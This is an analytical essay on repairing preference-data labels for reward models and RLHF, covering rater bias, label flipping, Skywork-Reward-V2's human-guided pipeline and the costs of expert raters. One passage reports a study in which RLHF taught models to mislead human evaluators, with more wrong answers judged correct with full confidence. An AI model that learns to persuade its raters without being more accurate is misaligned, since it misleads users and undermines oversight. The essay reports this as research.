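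If raters are giving evidence about a fact, the dissenter may know something the others don't. Coyne notes that people in a situation can often anticipate harms that outsiders miss. The right response is to find out why the dissenter objected. If raters are instead giving evidence about a community's views, deleting the dissenting label makes the estimate of those views less accurate.

If raters have authority as representatives of the public, the designers need a fair rule for combining their judgements, such as a majority vote. Coyne advises against validating such labels by agreement between raters or by the designers' gold labels, but most cleaning methods depend on one of these checks.

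Coyne places HH-RLHF in the evidence group because Anthropic let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A developer who uses reward models to flip a quarter of those labels is replacing the workers' interpretation with the models' output. That may produce a better assistant, but it would be misleading to say that the public had chosen how the assistant behaves. Coyne calls it "misattribution" when a company describes its raters' role differently from how it uses them.

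Vague instructions can also mix the purposes within one dataset. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but they weren't clearly told whose standard to apply. Some may have followed company policy as they understood it, and others their own views. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters' agreement is often so low. Analysing the choices alone can't show afterwards which standard a rater had in mind, though a written justification might.

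### Why labels alone can't reveal a shared bias

People who favour better protocols have a more general argument about systematic error. They say that when raters share a bias, their labels alone can't reveal it, and that a detector trained on those labels inherits the bias. If both claims are true, finding the errors takes information from outside the labels.

The first premise follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Let q(y) be the real quality of an answer, L(y) its length, and b the strength of a taste for length that all raters share. The log-odds that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ are then

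q(y₁) − q(y₂) + b[L(y₁) − L(y₂)].

Unbiased raters would produce exactly the same probabilities if the quality of an answer really were q(y) + bL(y), so no number of labels could distinguish biased raters from a real benefit of length. The developer can easily see that longer answers win more often, but not whether they deserve to. If some raters didn't favour length, the labels could show that there were two groups of raters, but not which group was right.

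An example for the second premise is a set of 1,000 pairs in which the shorter answer is better but 70% of the labels favour the longer one. A detector that fits these labels well will predict that the longer answer wins, so it will flag the 300 labels that favour the shorter one, which are the only correct labels. Flipping or removing them raises the error rate from 70% to 100%. If only 40% of the labels had favoured the longer answer, the same detector would have flagged the wrong labels. A shared bias therefore defeats this kind of cleaning only where it influences raters more than quality does.

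The second premise is too strong, because a language model has learned from much more than the labels. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, trained larger models on answers written by smaller ones, mistakes included. The larger models outperformed the smaller ones in all four settings, but did much worse than when they were trained on correct answers. Their earlier training apparently let them resist some of the errors. The information from that training still comes from outside the labels, but it is already in the model.

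A preference for longer answers is the easiest shared bias to handle, because a developer can count words. The developer can compare labels on answers of similar length, or have careful raters judge some pairs in which the better answer is shorter. A preference for answers that flatter the rater's ideas is harder to handle, because somebody has to define flattery and then recognise it in thousands of answers, some of which praise ideas that are good.

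Reward models also carry over biases of this kind from other data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to tag the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score, holding the others constant. Eloquence added 1.40 points before the model was trained on HH-RLHF and 0.81 afterwards. The human labels had apparently reduced how much the model rewarded eloquence, so a developer who used the earlier model to clean the dataset might have removed some of the labels that corrected it. The later model was still sensitive to tone, and its scores were more likely to contradict the human preference when the researchers rewrote responses to sound more positive.

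Labelling errors are hardest to repair when a wrong answer persuades the rater, because the rater has no sense of having guessed. The 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* measured how often human evaluators misjudged a model's answers to questions. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% after RLHF with a reward designed for the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a general one. The model had become more convincing but no more accurate. Evaluators also marked more of its wrong arguments as correct with complete confidence, so asking raters how sure they were would not have identified the bad labels.

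Majority voting can only improve labels up to a limit, and when the average error rate is above one half, it is likely to make them worse. The evaluators judged single answers instead of pairs, so the figures don't carry over directly to preference data. But the result suggests that a developer can't rely on a single measurement of a protocol's error rate, because the same raters can become less reliable as training makes the model more persuasive.

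### Information from outside the labels

For some labelling errors, supporters of cleaning are clearly right that a tool or a stronger model can supply the missing information afterwards. A script can find dead links in a million answers. Ye and colleagues checked generated database queries by running them, which shows whether a query works, however persuasive its explanation is. But tools only help with claims that a program can check, and if a program can decide which answer is right, the developer may not need a rater's label.

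A stronger model can check far more labels, but it is harder to tell whether its judgements are right. Revel and colleagues found that their reward model, even after training on HH-RLHF, scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo matched the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched it both before and after that training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted it both times. Revel and colleagues conclude that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the human raters'.

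When models agree that a label is wrong, the rater may have made a mistake, or the models may share a preference that people don't. Another model can't settle this if it has learned the same preference. Models trained on human preferences may also share the raters' bias towards long or confident answers, in which case they will accept the labels that need repair. To check for these problems, the developer needs some judgements from people with the time, knowledge and tools to avoid these biases. For factual questions, a few hundred such judgements may be enough to test a method of detecting errors. For questions of values, there may be no fact to check against, so the developer must still decide whose judgement counts.

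### Repairing the examples instead of the labels

Ye and colleagues tested a different kind of repair, using comparisons between answers to choose which ones the model should imitate. Their study covered maths problems, database queries and safe responses to instructions. Small models stood in for unreliable people, making mistakes both when writing example answers and when choosing between pairs of answers. Ye and colleagues expected these mistakes to be systematic, because they come from failures of reasoning, and therefore hard to correct with methods designed for random label flips.

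Larger models first learned to imitate the flawed examples. Further training with DPO on the flawed comparisons improved them little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. DPO did help when the models were given perfect comparisons on the maths problems, so the flawed comparisons were at least partly responsible for the poor results.

DPO has a setting that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A weak penalty worked best when the comparisons were perfect, but when they were unreliable it let the model exploit errors in the feedback, and only a strong penalty gave any improvement. However, a strong penalty also keeps the model close to its starting point, which already includes errors learned from the examples.

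Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, spends the same comparisons on the examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the judge prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
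5. Train a fresh model on the revised examples, and repeat.

This did better than DPO in all four simulated settings. Replacing examples without asking the judge made the models worse, so even poor comparisons had some training value.

Ye and colleagues say that the examples improve as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. This needs a further condition. Let u be the share of prompts where the old answer is wrong and the new one right, v the share where the reverse is true, and c the judge's accuracy on both. Without the limit on replacements, one round changes the share of correct examples by

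cu − (1 − c)v.

If the new answers are at least as accurate overall as the old ones, a judge that picks the correct answer more than half the time will improve the dataset. But if only the new answer is correct in 10% of cases and only the old one is correct in 40%, a judge with 60% accuracy makes the dataset worse by ten percentage points. The method therefore depends on the model writing better answers than its teachers, which the larger models in this study could do.

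The researchers repeated the test with people under time pressure. Workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions in one to two minutes each, and had 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps. Another chose to replace this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model more than DPO did.

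The human results most resembled the simulations with poor examples but reliable comparisons, so the workers could probably still compare these answers well in under a minute. Being rushed is also different from being unable to judge the answers. The study didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model, which may respond differently to unreliable comparisons.

This method can repair pairs in which both answers are bad, because it brings in new answers. It still relies on the judge, though. If workers regularly preferred fluent wrong answers to plain correct ones, c would fall below one half on those prompts, and each round would add more wrong answers to the training data.

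## Whether relabelling works without a better rater protocol

A developer who sends old pairs to new raters still has to decide how those raters should work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* provides the most direct evidence on how much that decision matters. Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, cleaned them using both people and models, and kept 26 million. During this work, it had the same annotators relabel pairs under three different protocols.

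### How Skywork's pipeline works

The work had two stages. Stage 1 covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Before anyone judged a pair, a language model wrote a description of it that gave the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what the user probably wanted, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.

Annotators then relabelled some of the pairs to produce gold labels. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a model run any code. They could consult language models about anything else, but the final judgement had to be their own. They also corrected the model's description of the pair.

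Each round used these gold labels to guide the labelling of other pairs:

1. Skywork trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the gold labels.
2. For each gold pair, the pipeline fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched eight if the reward model gave the gold label a probability p of one half or less, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up. That means four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9, so most new pairs resembled those the reward model got wrong.
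3. Several language models labelled the fetched pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model answered more than once, and the pipeline combined the verdicts.
4. Annotators added more gold labels, and the next round began.

Stage 2 covered tens of millions of pairs without further human judgements. It used two reward models, the best one from Stage 1 and one trained only on gold labels. The pipeline kept a pair if the gold-trained model agreed with the pair's original label and either the Stage 1 model or the language models agreed too. It used the language models only for pairs where the Stage 1 model disagreed with the label.

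A reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on the 26 million remaining pairs averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

### What each part of the pipeline added

In an early version of Skywork's project, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs left the reward model no better than the initial one.

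Skywork then compared ways of curating new pairs in the first round of Stage 1. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, which could easily be chance. Filtering by people raised the score 2.3 points above the starting model's. Showing the language models similar gold pairs as examples added another 0.9 points.

The comparison of protocols came from the same round. Skywork gave its annotators three similar sets of pairs, and they worked differently on each:

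| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with the model-written description and guideline | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search, code execution and model assistance | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the test, Skywork checked that reward models trained on the three sets scored within 0.6 points of each other. The 0.4-point gain from plain relabelling is smaller than that, so it may only reflect differences between the sets. The gain from the full protocol is far too large for those differences to explain.

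The 3.2 points equal the 2.3 from people plus the 0.9 from gold examples, which makes sense because the protocol test left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. If so, seven eighths of the benefit disappeared when the annotators worked without their guidelines and tools, even though Skywork still had people relabelling pairs and models learning from their labels. This is strong evidence that a second human opinion is not enough to repair a dataset.

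Some of the protocol improvements may be cheap. Language models wrote the guidelines, and people who checked a sample of 500 rated them 4.03 out of 5 on average. Skywork didn't test search, code execution and model assistance separately, so its experiment can't show which of them were worth paying for.

The test also has weaknesses. It covered only one of eight rounds, because each round depends on the one before and repeating all of them would have taken too long. The same annotators worked under all three protocols, so practice may have helped them on whichever set they labelled last. Several of the benchmarks test whether a model recognises correct answers, where search and running code should help most, so the gap might be smaller for matters of taste.

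A longer comparison, without the protocol variations, suggests that human guidance keeps helping after the first round. After eight rounds, the average score was 72.2 with no curation, 74.2 with curation by models alone, and 79.0 with human guidance. Curation by models alone therefore produced less than a third of the improvement seen with human guidance. The model-only version also had some indirect human help, since it filtered pairs that the human-guided pipeline had selected for collection.

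The finished reward model was also useful outside these benchmarks. It agreed with people on 81.2% of an internal test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. When Skywork used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning, the assistant averaged 40.9 on four chat tests, compared with 31.6 when trained with an older Skywork reward model of the same size. Neither result shows how much of the benefit came from the protocol.

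### How well each method reproduces the gold labels

Skywork also relabelled the gold pairs in four ways and counted how often each reproduced the gold label.

| Method of relabelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models only | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

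If the gold labels are right, then by the (1 − 2ε)² rule, a label from the full hybrid method on a close objective pair would be worth 0.74 of a clean label. A label on such a pair would be worth 0.38 if it came from people without model tools and 0.25 if it came from language models alone.

However, this comparison favours the hybrid method. Annotators used search and language models to make the gold labels, so another method that uses language models will tend to repeat any mistakes those tools caused. The examples in the prompt are also gold labels, and they can teach the models the habits of Skywork's annotators, who numbered fewer than 20. A person labelling without model tools might be marked wrong for a correct label.

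The rater protocol matters less for objective pairs, because running a program or finding a reliable source usually shows which response is better. For subjective pairs, 84% agreement may only mean that the models learned to follow the same guidelines as the annotators. Skywork acknowledges that its guidelines make labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences.

### Why flipping worked for Skywork

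In an experiment, Skywork took the pairs that seemed mislabelled from the 14 million it had discarded, flipped their labels, and added them to the training data. The 8B model's average score rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. In PrefCleanBench, however, flipping labels usually did worse than removing the pairs, and often worse than no cleaning.

The most likely explanation is that Skywork chose its flips more accurately. It had people judge random samples of the pairs that different reward models would keep or flip:

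| Reward models making the decision | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older public models together | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from Stage 1 | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained only on gold labels | 84% | 88% |
| Stage 1 model and gold-trained model together | 86% | 92% |

When 60% of flips are right, the flipped labels have a 40% error rate, and each is worth about 0.04 of a clean label on close pairs. When 92% are right, each is worth about 0.71. So a developer using ordinary public reward models gains almost nothing by keeping the flipped pairs, and may lose a lot if the mistakes are systematic. The committee of public models that Yeh and Li used in PrefCleanBench included a version of one of the two models Skywork tested.

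These percentages may exaggerate the gold-trained model's advantage. Skywork doesn't identify who judged the samples. If the judges were the annotators who made the gold labels, a model trained on those labels would naturally agree with them.

Better evidence comes from Skywork's longer comparison, which started from the same pool of pairs with and without human guidance. With guidance, adding flipped pairs improved the reward model at all nine checkpoints, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. Without it, flipping made the model worse at seven of the nine. The type of question can't explain this difference, because both versions drew on the same pool. The gold labels probably can. (Some of the guided flips were also direct human verdicts, which makes them relabelling rather than flipping in the strict sense.)

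The mix of questions may still explain part of the difference between Skywork and PrefCleanBench. Skywork classed about three quarters of its pairs as objective, and its annotators discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. Reversing a wrong label fixes an objective pair, but it doesn't fix a poor prompt, and Yeh and Li's committee flagged many pairs with poor prompts.

The two projects also trained different kinds of model. Skywork trained a reward model, which can learn something from the order of two poor answers. Yeh and Li first trained an assistant to imitate the chosen answers, so a mistaken flip gave it a worse answer to copy. Skywork did not report training an assistant with the reward model it built from flipped pairs. It calls that model experimental and says it lacked the budget to check the flipped data thoroughly.

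These results also affect how to read other audits by reward models. *When Data is the Algorithm* found that an independent reward model often scored the rejected answer higher in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, and took this as a sign that the datasets' labels were misaligned. If that model was no more accurate than the public ones Skywork tested, people would side with the original label in about 40% of these disagreements.

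### Comparing cleaned data with new data

Skywork's 8B model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench. Among the conventional 70B reward models that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, the best scores were 82.4% and 73.7%. NVIDIA's generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score, reached 85.5% and 78.6% when they averaged 32 attempts. Skywork's higher scores seem to show that cleaning old pairs works better than collecting new ones, especially since its model is much smaller.

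But the advantage disappeared when Skywork used a different 8B base model. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same 26 million pairs, scored 82.6% and 73.4%, almost the same as NVIDIA's best conventional models and below its best generative ones.

A reward model that Skywork trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset scored 70.4% on RM-Bench and 62.7% on JudgeBench, much lower than the 78.5% and 68.9% that Wang and colleagues had reached with the same data. The labels were the same, so the difference must come from the base model and the training.

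Skywork compared about 40 public datasets, including HelpSteer3. Training on HelpSteer3 gave an average score of 68.2% across the seven benchmarks, close to the 69.4% from the best single dataset and the 68.9% from all the datasets together. Training on the 26 million cleaned pairs gave a much higher score than any of these, but that set is about 640 times the size of HelpSteer3.

Skywork also trained an 8B model on 290,000 cleaned pairs, a dataset closer in size to HelpSteer3. That model averaged more than 73.5% on the six benchmarks in Skywork's test, compared with about 69% for HelpSteer3. This is some evidence that the cleaned data was better as well as larger, although it still had seven times as many pairs.

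Even a perfectly matched comparison between these datasets wouldn't show that cleaning can replace a better protocol, because Skywork's cleaning relied on one. Skywork reused old prompts and answers, but its annotators worked under a demanding protocol and their judgements guided the rest of the process. Its pool may also have contained NVIDIA's data, since it drew on public datasets and HelpSteer3 was already available. Skywork did show that a developer can apply a better protocol to old pairs and use the resulting labels to guide the cleaning of many more.

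### What the cleaning models had learned from

Even cleaning without any new human labels relies on reward models that learned from somebody's labels. Skywork's project began with an updated version of its own earlier dataset of about 80,000 pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list where that dataset's labels came from:

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | Source of the labels |
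|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | People |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 |
| Magpie | 59,539 | ArmoRM, a reward model |

About 17% of the pairs had human labels, and just over half of those came from NVIDIA's multi-rater protocol. The WildGuardMix labels recorded whether a prompt was harmful and whether the response refused it. Liu and colleagues turned these into preferences with a rule that favoured refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

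The model-labelled part also needed human judgement. ArmoRM often gave higher scores to answers from an 8B Llama model than to answers from 70B ones, and the researchers suspected it was biased. They subtracted small amounts from the scores of the weaker models' answers until the ranking matched what they expected. They reported that this worked in practice, but they did not look for the best adjustment.

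Many other reward models share this ancestry, including most of the six-model committee used to clean the data in PrefCleanBench. One member is Skywork's earlier 27B model. INF-ORM and GRM were trained on the same or very similar data, and QRM is built on the same base model. ArmoRM supplied most of the labels in Skywork's dataset. The origins of the sixth model, LDL-Reward, are less clear.

The votes behind this committee's majority are therefore much less independent than those of six unrelated judges. Skywork found the same problem on RewardBench, where 16 of the 20 best models used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. This may be why combining two public reward models did not make Skywork's flips more accurate.

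Several committee members had also been trained on labels from HelpSteer2, one of the four benchmark datasets the committee was cleaning. Its good result there may depend partly on the care NVIDIA took in collecting those labels.

Automatic cleaning relies partly on earlier rater protocols, but it is hard to say how much. HelpSteer2 makes up only 9% of Skywork's earlier dataset, and nobody in these studies retrained the cleaning models without it. Skywork's reward model trained on HelpSteer2 alone averaged 63.6%, compared with 67.0% for a model trained on one of the larger Magpie datasets with labels from ArmoRM. HelpSteer2's careful human labels may have mattered mainly in combination with other data.

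ArmoRM was trained on 700,000 pairs, more than half of which were labelled by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. General-purpose models in turn depend on human labels that their developers collected. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, even though they had the strongest models.

### Whether stronger models change the result

The 0.1-point gain from model-only curation depends on the models used. In the early rounds, Skywork used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It later added stronger ones, including some that could search the web, but it couldn't afford to run the best reasoning models on all the data.

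Skywork did test all of its language models together as a single judge. The group averaged 86.0% on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8B reward model trained without flipped pairs. Its strengths were different, though:

| Benchmark | Language models voting together | Skywork's 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (correct answers) | 87.8% | 80.0% |
| PPE Correctness (correct answers) | 89.6% | 83.4% |
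| PPE Preference (human votes) | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 82.6% | 86.4% |

On questions with a correct answer, models working alone could probably now clean data much better than the 0.1-point result suggests. Their advantage disappears on the other two benchmarks, where preferences matter more. Skywork did not repeat its curation test with this stronger group of models, so it is unclear how much the trained reward model would improve.

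A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that Skywork's 8B reward model scored higher than a large Qwen judge on RewardBench 2. But in early experiments, assistants became significantly worse when trained on labels derived from the reward model's scores, so the researchers chose the Qwen judge. Skywork measured all of its ablations by benchmark scores, so those results call for caution too.

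Agreement among models doesn't prove that a label is right either. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three model judges compared pairs of grammar corrections, and four people checked 100 of the results. When the people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label in 77.4% of pairs where the models were unanimous and 57.9% where they split. Each group had at most 50 pairs, so the gap may be partly due to chance. But even unanimous models seem to have disagreed with the human consensus fairly often.

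Model labels can still be better than poor human ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced labels in HH-RLHF with those of a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small test with human judges, using a training method called IPO, the assistant trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons with one trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, which the researchers consider more sensitive to wrong labels, the original labels produced the better assistant.

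Model judges may need a better protocol as much as people do. Skywork's researchers noticed in early experiments that language models labelled pairs more accurately when given written criteria for each pair. They left this out of their main results because they had not studied it enough.

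## How far relabelling by hand can scale

Human judgements improved Skywork's data more than model labels did, but collecting them was slow. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a team of fewer than 20 annotators judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At 2,500 a week, the same team would need 200 years to judge all 26 million pairs that Skywork kept.

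The cost is less of an obstacle. Skywork estimates that each judged pair cost 10 to 70 cents, so judging all 26 million once would cost between $2.6 million and $18 million. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) assume 50 cents to a dollar for a human label, which would raise the total to between $13 million and $26 million. They put a cheap model-generated label at about a tenth of a cent, and the compute to train on one example at 0.03 cents or less. Human judgement is therefore by far the largest cost when a developer uses it on every pair.

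It is unclear how many pairs Skywork's annotators checked. According to the paper's appendix on budgeting, fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, and human effort covered "a couple percent" of the final 26 million pairs, which is also about 500,000. But even at 3,000 pairs a week, judging that many would have taken more than three years. The 500,000 may be a loose upper limit, and the weekly figure may leave out some of the researchers' own unpaid labelling. Skywork used one human judgement for every 50 pairs it kept if the 500,000 is right, or one for every 200 to 300 if the weekly figure is right.

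The figure of 200 years mostly reflects the size of the team. If 20 people share 2,500 pairs a week, each judges 125, which takes about ten hours even at Skywork's maximum of five minutes per pair. At 125 pairs per person per week, about 5,300 people could finish in nine months. NVIDIA used more than 6,400 raters for HelpSteer3-Preference, so hiring that many is possible. Zhu and colleagues put the cost of ten annotations per comment in Civil Comments at $2 million, which corresponds to about 140 million judgements, but each of those took only a glance at a short comment.

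### What expert raters cost

Skywork's price applies to relatively easy pairs. Its annotators gave priority to pairs that a model had classed as objective and uncontroversial. To save time, a model also judged many answers correct or incorrect before an annotator read them. Some pairs were so difficult that they needed a specialist, and the researchers considered models with tools the only practical alternative to paying experts.

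At 70 cents for five minutes, a rater earns $8.40 an hour. Experts cost far more. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports rates from Mercor, which supplies specialists to AI developers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports a recruiter's offer of $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers. The table shows what five-minute judgements would cost at these rates.

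| Rater | Hourly pay | One judgement | 26 million judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $2.58 | $67 million |
| Average Mercor contractor | $111 | $9.25 | $241 million |
| Doctor | $110–250 | $9.17–20.83 | $238–542 million |
| Civil rights lawyer | $400 | $33.33 | $867 million |

The developer also pays the supplier's fee. The last two rows are only a rough guide because advertised pay varies so much. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a tally for December 2026 by the job board AITraining.jobs, lists median rates for law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

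Most research groups could not afford these sums, but the largest AI companies could. Mercor says it pays its contractors over $4 million a day, which adds up to $241 million in about two months. The industry already buys that much expert time, but mostly for other work, and relabelling old pairs would have to compete with that work. Mercor's chief executive says demand for experts is three to four times what the company can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is even roughly right, a developer that wanted thousands more specialists would have to outbid others or accept less qualified people.

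### What a larger workforce can't fix

A larger workforce is also harder to keep consistent. Zhu and colleagues describe some raters who call a post harmful only if it contains openly offensive words, and others who also count milder trolling. Even if each rater is consistent, a dataset labelled by both groups will contain contradictory labels. OpenAI's researchers could settle such questions for InstructGPT's raters in a shared chat room, but this would be hard with 5,000 people. With several vendors, labels may also differ because each vendor trains its raters differently, as NVIDIA suspected of its two vendors.

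Screening reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues gave candidates a 25-question test and accepted those who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time (at least 18 questions). A rater whose true rate of agreement is 65% has a 31% chance of passing such a test, and one whose true rate is 75% has a 27% chance of failing it. A longer test would misjudge fewer candidates but cost more per candidate. About half of the candidates failed, so a developer that needed 5,300 raters might have to test more than 11,000 people.

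Raters' standards can also drift over time, and tired raters probably make more mistakes. Skywork doesn't report accuracy by hour or by month, so its nine months of labelling can't show how large these effects are. How companies organise the work can make fatigue worse. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a Mercor contractor whose first project ended within days. She started her next Mercor project, rating chatbot conversations, on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep, because she feared that this project would disappear too.

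Practice can have the opposite effect, as it seems to have done in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. A developer that hires thousands of people for a few weeks would get little of this benefit. A small, stable team keeps its experience but can't label as many pairs.

Difficult answers take even longer to check. A model can write a long program in under a minute, but OpenAI's contractors spent a median of 50 minutes reviewing code for each task. Reviewing 26 million pairs at that pace would take about 22 million hours and cost $2.4 billion at Mercor's average pay. As models improve, they can produce more difficult answers at little extra cost, but each one takes a person longer to check.

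### Labels on old answers

Even if people relabelled every pair perfectly, most of the labels would describe answers written by older models. If one answer in a pair is confused and the other slightly less confused, the correct label marks the second as better. But a newer model would be very unlikely to write either, so training it on this pair with DPO mainly changes their relative probability. If the developer first trains the model to imitate chosen answers, as Yeh and Li did in PrefCleanBench, imitating the correctly chosen answer could even make the model worse.

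Machine translation has the same problem. Companies often train translation models on professional editors' corrections of an earlier system's output. *StalePO* (2026) calls such data *stale* for a model if, in a substantial share of examples, the preferred version beats the model's current output on only a few aspects of quality and is worse on the rest. Editors tend to keep much of the wording they are given, so their corrections still resemble the old system's translations. A company that translates millions of passages a month can't afford to have editors redo this work whenever it replaces the model. The model can still learn from the old corrections on the few aspects where they are better, but the training method has to keep it from imitating them on the rest.

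*CroCo* (2026) tested how much it matters which model wrote the answers. When EuroLLM-9B learned from pairs written by another model, aya-3B, it improved by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. Training on pairs of its own answers worked much better, with wins in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the answers rather than their quality. But aya-3B is a smaller model, not an older version of EuroLLM-9B, so this is only indirect evidence about ageing.

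*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that a model's own answers worked better for DPO on maths and coding, while other models' answers worked better on open-ended tasks such as creative writing and personal recommendations. One possible reason for the open-ended result is that a model's own answers to such prompts are too similar for it to learn much from them. Mixing the two sources worked better than using either alone.

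Old pairs may stay useful for longer if they train a reward model, which can then score the assistant's current answers. Skywork trained its reward model only on existing public pairs, yet the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with it scored slightly higher on four chat tests than Meta's instruction-tuned version, at 40.9 against 40.2. However, a reward model trained on old pairs may be less reliable when the assistant starts to produce answers unlike any in those pairs.

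The simplest remedy is to keep the old prompts and have a current model write new answers. Skywork tried this first but couldn't afford to do it at scale. New answers also need new labels, so the developer loses most of the value of the old ones.

Expert judgements can lose value quickly too. An article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*, quotes a speech and language specialist who corrected a model's work for Mercor. She said the model learned enough from her corrections within a few weeks to depend less on her expertise. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that a developer should buy expert judgements on mistakes its current model still makes.

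### Better protocols face the same limits

Better rater protocols face all of these limits. They draw on the same small supply of experts, their labels also age, and each judgement usually takes longer. On the Mercor contractor's first project, hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer good. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. The main advantage of collecting new data is that the comparisons can use the current model's answers.

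Because both approaches are expensive, a better comparison than the price of a label is how much each improves the final model per dollar. In Skywork's comparison of protocols, the full protocol improved the reward model eight times as much as plain relabelling did, so it could cost up to eight times as much per pair without costing more per point gained. Skywork doesn't report the cost of each protocol, but its most expensive pairs cost only seven times as much as its cheapest, at 70 cents and 10 cents. The comparison is rough, because the gain from plain relabelling was small enough to be due to chance.

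Developers often have to split one budget between preference labels and example answers. Wang, Verma and colleagues divided budgets of up to 15,000 examples between answers for a model to imitate and data for preference or reinforcement learning. With models of about 8 billion parameters, results on most tasks stayed within 10% of the best across 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits. A developer short of raters could therefore buy fewer preference labels without a large loss in performance. But a 10% loss is larger than the gain from many cleaning methods, so the split can matter as much as the choice of method.

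### Stretching a few human labels

Since people can't judge every pair, the practical option is to use their labels to guide models that judge the rest. Skywork's budgeting appendix prices the three parts of its pipeline separately, so the total cost is approximately

(gold labels × price) + (guided model labels × price) + (filtered pairs × price).

In Skywork's example, a gold label costs 50 cents, a guided model label 5 cents and a filtered pair 1 cent, and the developer has $50,000. Buying 100,000 gold labels would use all of it. The appendix's suggested alternative is to buy 50,000 gold labels and spend the other $25,000 on 500,000 guided labels and several million filtered pairs. But the guided labels alone would cost $25,000, leaving nothing for the filtering. The budget would cover 50,000 gold labels, 200,000 guided labels and 1.5 million filtered pairs. The formula also leaves out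 the cost of training the reward models.

Time may limit relabelling by hand more than money does. At 2,500 judgements a week, a team like Skywork's would take 20 weeks to produce 50,000 gold labels. Skywork suggests stopping when another million curated pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points, to the benchmark average.

This method only works if the gold labels cover the kinds of pairs that the models will judge. Skywork's team estimated that information requests and coding made up over 70% of its data and role playing only 0.37%. A random sample of 100,000 gold pairs would therefore include about 370 role-playing pairs, enough to measure a model judge's accuracy on them to within a few percentage points. A sample of 1,000 would include about four, too few to be much use for this. A developer can label more of the rare kinds, but only if it knows which ones matter.

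Skywork labelled clear pairs first, which made its gold set larger but probably left it with few disputed pairs. About a quarter of its data was moderately or highly controversial. For those pairs, the most similar gold examples may be easier cases, and a model that follows them could be confidently wrong. High accuracy on the gold set wouldn't reveal these errors, because that set has few such pairs.

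The models also need to make different mistakes from the raters, or they can't help find the raters' errors. Suppose raters mislabel 10% of pairs and a model mislabels 15%. The table compares a model that makes mistakes independently of the raters with one that repeats most of their mistakes.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that both get wrong | 1.5% | 8% |
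| Pairs on which rater and model agree | 78% | 91% |
| Raters' mistakes that the model contradicts | 85% | 20% |

The second model agrees with the raters more often but would miss four fifths of their mistakes, so agreement with ordinary raters is a poor way to choose a model judge for this purpose.

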